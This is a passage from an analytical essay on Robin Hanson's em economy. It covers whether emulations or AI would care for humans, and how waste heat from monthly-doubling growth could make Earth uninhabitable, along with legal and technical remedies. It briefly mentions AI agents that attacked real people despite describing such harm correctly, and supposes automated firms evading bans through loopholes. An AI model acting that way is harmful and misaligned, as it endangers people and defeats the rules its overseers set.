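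The sociologist Steve Fuller, in a review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson quotes on his blog, doubts that shared ancestry would make ems kind to humans. Humans share ancestors with other primates, but language let them set themselves apart from the rest of nature. Fuller thinks ems could come to neglect humans as they developed in their own way, partly because they would find human needs hard to relate to. At best, he expects something like the sanctuaries people provide for protected species, where humans could live fairly free of pain but do little to change their situation. He suggests that Hanson consider a "zoopolis", a society whose laws formally include other species.

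Hanson replied that he had imagined humans living more like today's retirees. Nobody would forbid them to do anything, but they would leave the em cities because living there was expensive. He also thinks people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. Only about half of people who imagine stepping into a Star Trek transporter regard the person who comes out as themselves, while nearly all who imagine stepping out regard the person who went in as themselves. By that reasoning, ems should identify with humans more easily than humans identify with ems.

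But the transporter separates the two people by only a moment, and Hanson says that identification weakens with distance in both directions. He concedes that, with enough change after the em era, ems could see humans more as humans now see animals, even if ems and humans still spoke the same language.

Unlike chimpanzees, humans can explain what they need, hire lawyers and refuse to sell land. The comparison with apes is more worrying as evidence about sympathy. Many people like apes, and some give money to protect them, yet more than half of all primate species are threatened with extinction. Loggers and farmers clear the forests, though few of them have anything against apes. If ems felt about humans as people feel about orangutans, humans would have admirers and sanctuaries but could still lose most of their habitat.

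### Whether competition would leave ems human

Scott Alexander thinks competition could also change the ems. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, raising its profits each time. An automated fund then buys its shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy grows faster than ever, but nobody in it has any goal other than more growth.

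Alexander sees ems as an early stage of this process. He expects that within about ten minutes of the first ems, employers will find adjustments that remove sexual desire, and that they will add something like a permanent dose of stimulants. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander predicts that ems would end up as "cogs in the Ascended Economy", unable to think about anything except the task in front of them. If he is right, ems would not care about losing lakes or other parts of the natural world.

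Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates what human traits do. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the benefit doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander may notice problems or opportunities that they would miss if they stayed focused. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build good relationships, and love and sex help people do that. His example is Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays and would probably not get more done if drugs made him forget everything else. Hanson therefore expects employers to repair and repurpose human minds instead of gutting them, at least early on, but he gives no long-term assurances.

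A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that a small improvement would be enough to displace an unmodified em. Suppose an adjusted em does the same work with 10% less computing. If hardware costs $0.50 an hour, the adjustment saves five cents an hour. The em could pay its designers 5% of a $0.57 wage, or about three cents, and still undercut the original by about two cents. Copies of it could take over an industry, and the designers would have a strong incentive to look for the next adjustment.

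Hanson's defence is convincing for traits that help with work, such as curiosity and friendship. Fondness for rivers probably neither helps much nor uses much computing, so designers would gain little by removing it deliberately. They could still remove it by accident while changing something else, and no employer would pay to put it back. After many rounds of adjustment, ems' feelings about nature would then depend largely on luck.

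### Training an AI system to care

Alexander thinks Hanson's assumptions would lead to a fully automated economy if human-like minds were not an important part of the workforce. He sees some protection in how such an economy begins. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and every chain of ownership starts with human investors. A loop that served nobody, such as a steel company and a maker of mining robots that only traded with each other, should arise only by accident.

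But small errors could compound along such a chain. If 100 companies stand between a mine and a human customer, and each serves 99% of what the next one wants, about 37% of the original purpose survives (0.99^100).

Automated companies would also have only the scruples that someone had programmed into them. Alexander says that human companies already do things like paving over the Amazon for profit, and that an automated one might not even recognise this as wrong. Brazil could ban it, but a clever enough system would look for a loophole. A company whose goal was to raise its share value might accept the deaths of its shareholders. Alexander's most hopeful suggestion is that such companies might agree on laws among themselves to protect growth, and that these laws might stop them from killing everyone.

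An AI system has never been thirsty or cold, and knows about forests from text and pictures. But its developers can train it to value human life and a habitable planet, whereas an emulation inherits whatever feelings the scanned person had. A company could test the trained values before releasing a model and give them to every copy. It could also renew them every few months by training them into the next model, while an emulation's affection for its home town might not last a thousand subjective years.

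Developers could also leave the value out of each new model or train it badly. The AI agents that attacked real people could say that doing so was harmful, which suggests that a system can describe a value correctly without acting on it. Companies also consider their customers when deciding what to train. A mining firm that wants to drain a wetland will not pay for a model that refuses to plan the drainage if a rival sells one that agrees. With good training, AI systems could protect a human habitat more dependably than ems, but only if the people who commission the training want them to.

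### What caring would cost

Competition removes concern for humans or nature only when that concern makes an em more expensive to employ or less willing to work. An em who hopes that humans do well, and votes accordingly, is no more expensive than one who doesn't. But if an em gives half a cent an hour to protect farmland, a copy that keeps the money can offer to work for half a cent less. Ems who refuse to work for polluters would achieve even less, since copies of a more willing em would replace them.

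Rich owners can afford to spend more on humans than ordinary working ems can. Suppose two clans start with equal fortunes that would double every month, and one gives 1% of its profits to human habitats. After two years it has about 11% less than its rival, but it is still enormously rich and can keep giving. Caring about humans would therefore probably last longer among owners than among working ems. But owners may have to give up far more than 1% of their profits if humans need a river or a mild climate that industry could use.

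A few generous owners could provide some of what humans need. Once the economy had grown 4,000-fold, owners who received only a thousandth of world income could easily pay every human $10,000 a year. Ulrich reports that Joe Strout, who writes about mind uploading, suggested emulations could maintain enclosed habitats with air, food and water for humans if the Earth became too hot or contaminated to live on. A small group could do this without asking anyone else to change. Ulrich also hopes that emulations would get their materials from asteroids and their energy from solar arrays to avoid harming the Earth, but far more of them would have to cooperate.

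Clean air works the other way round, because a few careless owners can spoil it for everybody. Suppose 99.9% of industry stops releasing a poison that doesn't harm computers, while the other 0.1% keeps releasing it and doubles its output every month. After ten months, that 0.1% releases about as much as all of industry did at the start. So even if nearly all owners cared about clean air, they could fail to protect it unless they were also willing to force the rest to stop.

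## Waste heat and other damage that a land title does not stop

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into waste heat. Factory owners can filter poison out of smoke, but they cannot filter out this heat, and the air carries it over other people's land. Humans could therefore keep the title to all their land and still find it too hot to live on.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

People use about 20 terawatts of energy (a terawatt, or TW, is a trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, according to The Roots of Progress' *We should install a thermostat on the Earth*, and radiates nearly all of it back to space. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so extra heat warms the planet until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to estimate the warming.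 From today's average surface temperature of 288 K (15°C), it is

warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 67% | 39°C |
| 12.6 | 122,000 TW | 100% | 54°C |

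Waste heat now adds 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released. After doubling six times, it would add about 2.5, nearly as much as those gases do today. Between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings, machines would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. At that point, the temperature at which the planet radiates to space would have risen from about −18°C to 30°C, and the surface, which greenhouse gases keep warmer, would average about 69°C.

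Life would be in trouble well before then. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C could collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42°C the planet could start losing its water to space.

The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, cite climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect that heats the surface past the boiling point of water. If waste heat acts like sunlight, machines would reach that range after 9.3 to 10.3 doublings.

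| Energy use doubles every | 1% of absorbed sunlight | Runaway greenhouse | 100% of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 6 months | 9–10 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 18 months | 28–31 months | 38 months |
| 18 months | 9 years | 14–15 years | 19 years |
| 30 years | 180 years | 280–310 years | 380 years |

The bottom row is close to the growth of the past century. At the monthly doubling Hanson expects for output, the whole sequence fits into the one or two years of the em era. Shulman thinks energy supply could double that fast too. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he suggests that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth is close to the most energy use the planet can sustain. Five percent is roughly 10,000 TW. If it all came from reactors, the formula gives about 6°C of warming, which may already be too much for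 many ecosystems.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth's surface would reach 100°C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. They apply that rate to all energy use from the start, but AI uses only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 0.3% of its energy. If the growth started from AI's actual share, reaching 100°C would take a little over a century.

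The sea would delay the warming. If the top 70 metres of the ocean took up all the waste heat, that water would have warmed by only 4 or 5°C by the time machines were giving off heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the sun. Even if energy use then stayed constant, the water would at first warm by about another 3°C a month. But people live on land, as most of the machines would, and air over land warms much faster than the sea.

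An em economy might also start out dangerously hot. The population Hanson describes, a trillion ems running at 1,000 times human speed, would be safe for humans only if its hardware were far more efficient than a brain. With hardware like that of Hanson's 16-watt ems, which run about 260 times as fast as a human, this population would use 62 TW and barely warm the planet. With hardware only as efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts, it would use 20,000 TW, enough for 11°C of warming before the economy grew any further. Shulman thinks an Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 700 watts, has computing power close to a brain's. On such chips, the same population would release nearly six times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun.

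### Whether energy use would keep pace with output

Energy use can grow more slowly than output. Abbot and Malani find that between 1965 and 2020 the world's energy use grew by 2.07% a year and its output by about 3.3%, because each unit of energy produced 1.2% more every year. If ems kept that ratio, twelve doublings of output would raise energy use about 190-fold, to 3,900 TW, and the eventual warming would be a little over 2°C. Machines would heat the Earth as much as the sun does after 20 months instead of 13. Efficiency gains like those of the past would thus delay the danger from the first year of the em era to the second.

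To keep energy use constant, ems would have to halve the energy used per unit of output every month. Reversible computers could help, because running one at half speed roughly halves the energy it loses in each step. But doing twice as much computing with the same total heat would take four times as many computers, each running half as fast. After twelve months of this, an em that began the year at 1,000 times human speed would run at a quarter of human speed, and its economy would need 17 million times as much hardware. An economy that can only double its hardware every month could not build that much in time.

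Output can also grow in value without using more energy. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a play on one stage entertain far more people. Rich owners could spend their money on things like that, but an em on a subsistence wage has nothing to spare for them, and a Malthusian economy grows mostly by adding more such ems. AI companies have made large savings with better algorithms, yet AI's electricity demand has kept growing by about 15% a year, presumably because cheaper AI attracts more use.

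Forecasts of how waste heat would limit a slower economy differ widely. In Abbot and Malani's growth model, the economy reaches the heat limit in less than 100 years or never, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) argues that heat caps the size of the world economy even after it stops emitting carbon. In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), growth can continue only if people deal with the heat. A slow economy might find a way to do so in time, but an economy that doubles every month would need one within the year.

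### Reactors, panels and fossil fuels

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atoms, so all of it is new heat. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity produces three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. Fuel would not run out in time to stop the growth. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans implies that fusion could match the sunlight the Earth absorbs for about four million years.

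Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground, and they add heat only where they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most about 30% as much heat as reactors supplying the same energy. Today's panels do worse in a bright desert. Of every 100 watts of sunlight, pale sand might reflect 35, while a panel might reflect 5 and deliver 20 as electricity. The panel then adds 30 watts of heat, or 1.5 watts for each watt of electricity, which is half as much as the nuclear plant adds.

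Solar panels on all the world's ice-free land would deliver about 5,200 TW, eight doublings above today's energy use. An economy that ran on solar power would therefore take over farmland before it made the planet too hot for people. An economy that ran on nuclear reactors could leave people their farmland but release enough waste heat to make it too hot to work there.

Burning fossil fuels would do damage beyond the heat it releases. The Roots of Progress estimates that 13,600 terawatt-years of coal, oil and gas remain, which an economy doubling its energy use every month could burn in about a year. This would release roughly 40,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 13 times as much as the air holds now. If half of it stayed in the air, the concentration would rise about eightfold. But burning all that fuel would use only about 3% of the atmosphere's oxygen, so the loss of oxygen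 in Critch's story is much less likely than the loss of farmland.

### Moving the heat to space

Computers in orbit would shed their heat directly into space. Shulman sees little need to keep chips on Earth, and says the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, report that SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

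Hanson's point that travel is too slow for fast ems applies much more to other planets than to orbit. Sending a message to a station 550 kilometres up and getting a reply would take about four thousandths of a second, which a typical em would experience as four seconds. The same exchange with the Moon would feel like 43 minutes. An em city could move to orbit, keep its members within 15 kilometres of one another and still do business with Earth. The delay to orbit would hardly affect most AI systems.

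Getting computers into orbit is harder, because launches also release heat. If launching a kilogram burns 500 megajoules of fuel and each kilogram in orbit supports 20 watts of computing, the launch releases as much energy as running the same computers on the ground for nine and a half months. In a comment under Do the Math's *EcoSphere Lessons*, the physicist Tom Murphy gives a much more pessimistic rough estimate of 25 to 50 years. Even on the lower estimate, an economy that began moving only when the heat became dangerous would make the next nine months hotter. Factories on the Moon could avoid most launches from Earth, but somebody would have to build them early, when investments on Earth would pay far better.

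### What a body can stand and what a computer can stand

A resting human gives off about 120 watts of heat and in hot weather loses most of it by sweating. Sweating works less well as the wet-bulb temperature rises. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, and it is roughly the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. In theory, even a healthy adult resting in the shade cannot survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C.

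Recent experiments put the limit lower for people who are moving about. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports that in some climate-chamber tests, volunteers doing light activity began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 or 31°C. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* simulates people doing minimal daily activity for six hours, with a core body temperature of 38°C as the limit. The highest tolerable wet-bulb temperature was 33.3°C in warm, humid air but only 20.9°C in very hot, dry air, because air hotter than the skin heats the body and there is a limit to how fast a person can sweat. At an air temperature of 50°C, no level of humidity was tolerable.

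Some people already live in places where the heat comes close to the limit of what humans can survive. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* cites weather records from parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf where the wet-bulb temperature has briefly reached about 35°C.

A computer chip can work at 80°C, so it can still shed heat into air at 50°C if enough air flows past it. Suppose cooling makes up 10% of a data centre's costs and rises in proportion to the air it has to move. Outside air at 25°C is 55 degrees cooler than the chips. Twelve degrees of warming would reduce the gap to 43, so the fans would have to move 28% more air, and total costs would rise by about 3%. An economy that doubles every month would grow by that much in little more than a day. Costs might rise more for ems that relied on iced water, but the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information would rise by only about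 4%.

Machine owners would have a strong reason to stop the warming once the surface averaged 69°C, because their chips would then have hardly any margin before overheating. But waste heat would have doubled about two and a half times by then since reaching the level that causes 12°C of warming, which could make much of the Earth uninhabitable for humans. If it doubled monthly, that would take two and a half months, or some 200 subjective years for typical ems, who could decide throughout that time that the heat was still tolerable. Even at 69°C, an owner with 1% of the machines would bear only about 1% of the harm from its own heat, so it would gain little by cutting back alone.

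### Lawsuits, permits and enforcement

In many countries, a landowner can sue a neighbour for nuisance if the neighbour's smoke, noise or heat unreasonably interferes with the use of the land. Such lawsuits could work against local damage. An em city that used 3 TW and warmed its cooling water by 10°C would need about a third of the Amazon's flow, and a fishing town beside the outlet could identify the city as the source of the heat and sue it.

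Winning a lawsuit over waste heat might not save the town. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was harming its neighbours but let it keep operating if it paid them permanent damages. An em city could easily afford such damages. The townspeople could use the money to move, but only if somewhere else was still cool enough to live in.

Heat from thousands of cities mixes in the air, so no single defendant causes much of the damage. Courts may also leave such problems to regulators. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance claim over power companies' carbon emissions because Congress had given the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency. And if energy use doubles every month, waste heat will grow 64-fold during a six-month case.

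A cap on energy use would limit total waste heat directly. Suppose governments capped new heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1,220 TW, and gave every human an equal share of the permits. Each of eight billion people could rent out permits for about 150 kilowatts. If using the energy earned half a cent per kilowatt-hour after costs, each person would receive about $6,700 a year, and more as demand grew. The cap would protect the climate and give people without savings an income, but it would also give every machine owner a reason to want it repealed.

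How much the cap would reduce growth depends on how well other inputs can replace energy. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy's share of output is about 2%. In the standard production function they use, if everything else grew 4,096-fold while energy use stayed constant, output would be only 15% lower than if energy had grown too. But that function assumes other inputs can replace energy without limit, and a computer cannot run without electricity. If every extra em needs its own power, the population could grow under the cap only through better hardware or a move to space.

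Cheating would be easy to detect, because a city can hide how many ems it runs but not the infrared radiation that carries away its heat, which satellites can measure. Getting every powerful state to join would be harder. Shulman expects places such as the United Arab Emirates to welcome industry that others restrict, because the gains would be enormous, and says that a state that held back could fall behind militarily. He thinks the great powers might agree to slow down, perhaps to doubling once a year instead of once a month, but doubts that they would restrict growth drastically. Slowing to one doubling a year would postpone the runaway range from nine or ten months to nine or ten years, but only a limit on the total would prevent it.

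Governments could instead dim the sun. The Roots of Progress estimates that a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere would reflect 158 TW, and that delivery might eventually cost as little as 35 cents a kilogram. If the effect stayed proportional, offsetting heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would take 77 million tonnes and about $27 billion a year, which is very cheap for a rich machine economy. But crops would lose about a tenth of their light, and one more doubling of energy use would require twice as much dimming. Abbot and Malani note that even blocking all sunlight would only slightly postpone the limit. Dimming could delay it by a century for a slowly growing economy, but by only three or four months for one that doubled every month.

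Reserving farmland for humans would not protect it from waste heat, because the reserve shares its air with the rest of the planet. A world government could enforce a cap on waste heat, but it would need the power to shut down any city on Earth, which would also let it take any farm. Hanson's argument from precedent implies that human property would be safer under a treaty among rival states that monitored one another's heat, though one large state could make the treaty ineffective by refusing to sign.

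### Living indoors

If it became too hot outside, people could move into sealed, cooled buildings. The best-known trial of a sealed habitat is Biosphere 2, a glass-covered complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona with its own farm, rainforest and small coral reef. Eight people lived inside for two years from 1991. According to Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics*, the project cost about $200 million, or $25 million per crew member.

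After 16 months, oxygen had fallen from about 21% of the air to about 14.5%, largely because microbes in the rich soil used it faster than the plants replaced it. The crew were tired and irritable, and the managers had to pump in oxygen. All the pollinating insects died, as did most of the vertebrates. Murphy concludes that people cannot design a lasting ecosystem, and notes that no closed ecology has survived for even a century.

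His standard is stricter than humans would need in an em economy. If heat were the only problem, the air outside would still contain oxygen, and people could live in buildings that filtered and cooled it, even without rainforests. Making one person's food indoors from electricity, at 5% efficiency, would take 2.4 kilowatts. All of that energy would become heat indoors, and removing it would take another 0.8 kilowatts with an air conditioner that moved three watts of heat for each watt it used. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, food and cooling would cost each person about $1,400 a year. Eight billion people would need about 26 TW, which is more than the world uses today but only a fraction of a percent of what the machines would be using by the time the heat was dangerous.

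Paying for the building may be harder than paying for the power. At Biosphere 2's price, someone who needed a place by the ninth month of monthly doubling would have to start with about $49,000 invested and spend none of it. Mass production could make the buildings much cheaper, but people with no savings would still need someone to buy one for them.

The people inside would also depend on the machine economy every day. Biosphere 2 took its electricity and cooling from equipment outside the glass, and its crew recovered because people outside could deliver oxygen. If the outside air were at 50°C, a family in a sealed house could survive a power cut only if power returned before the house heated up.
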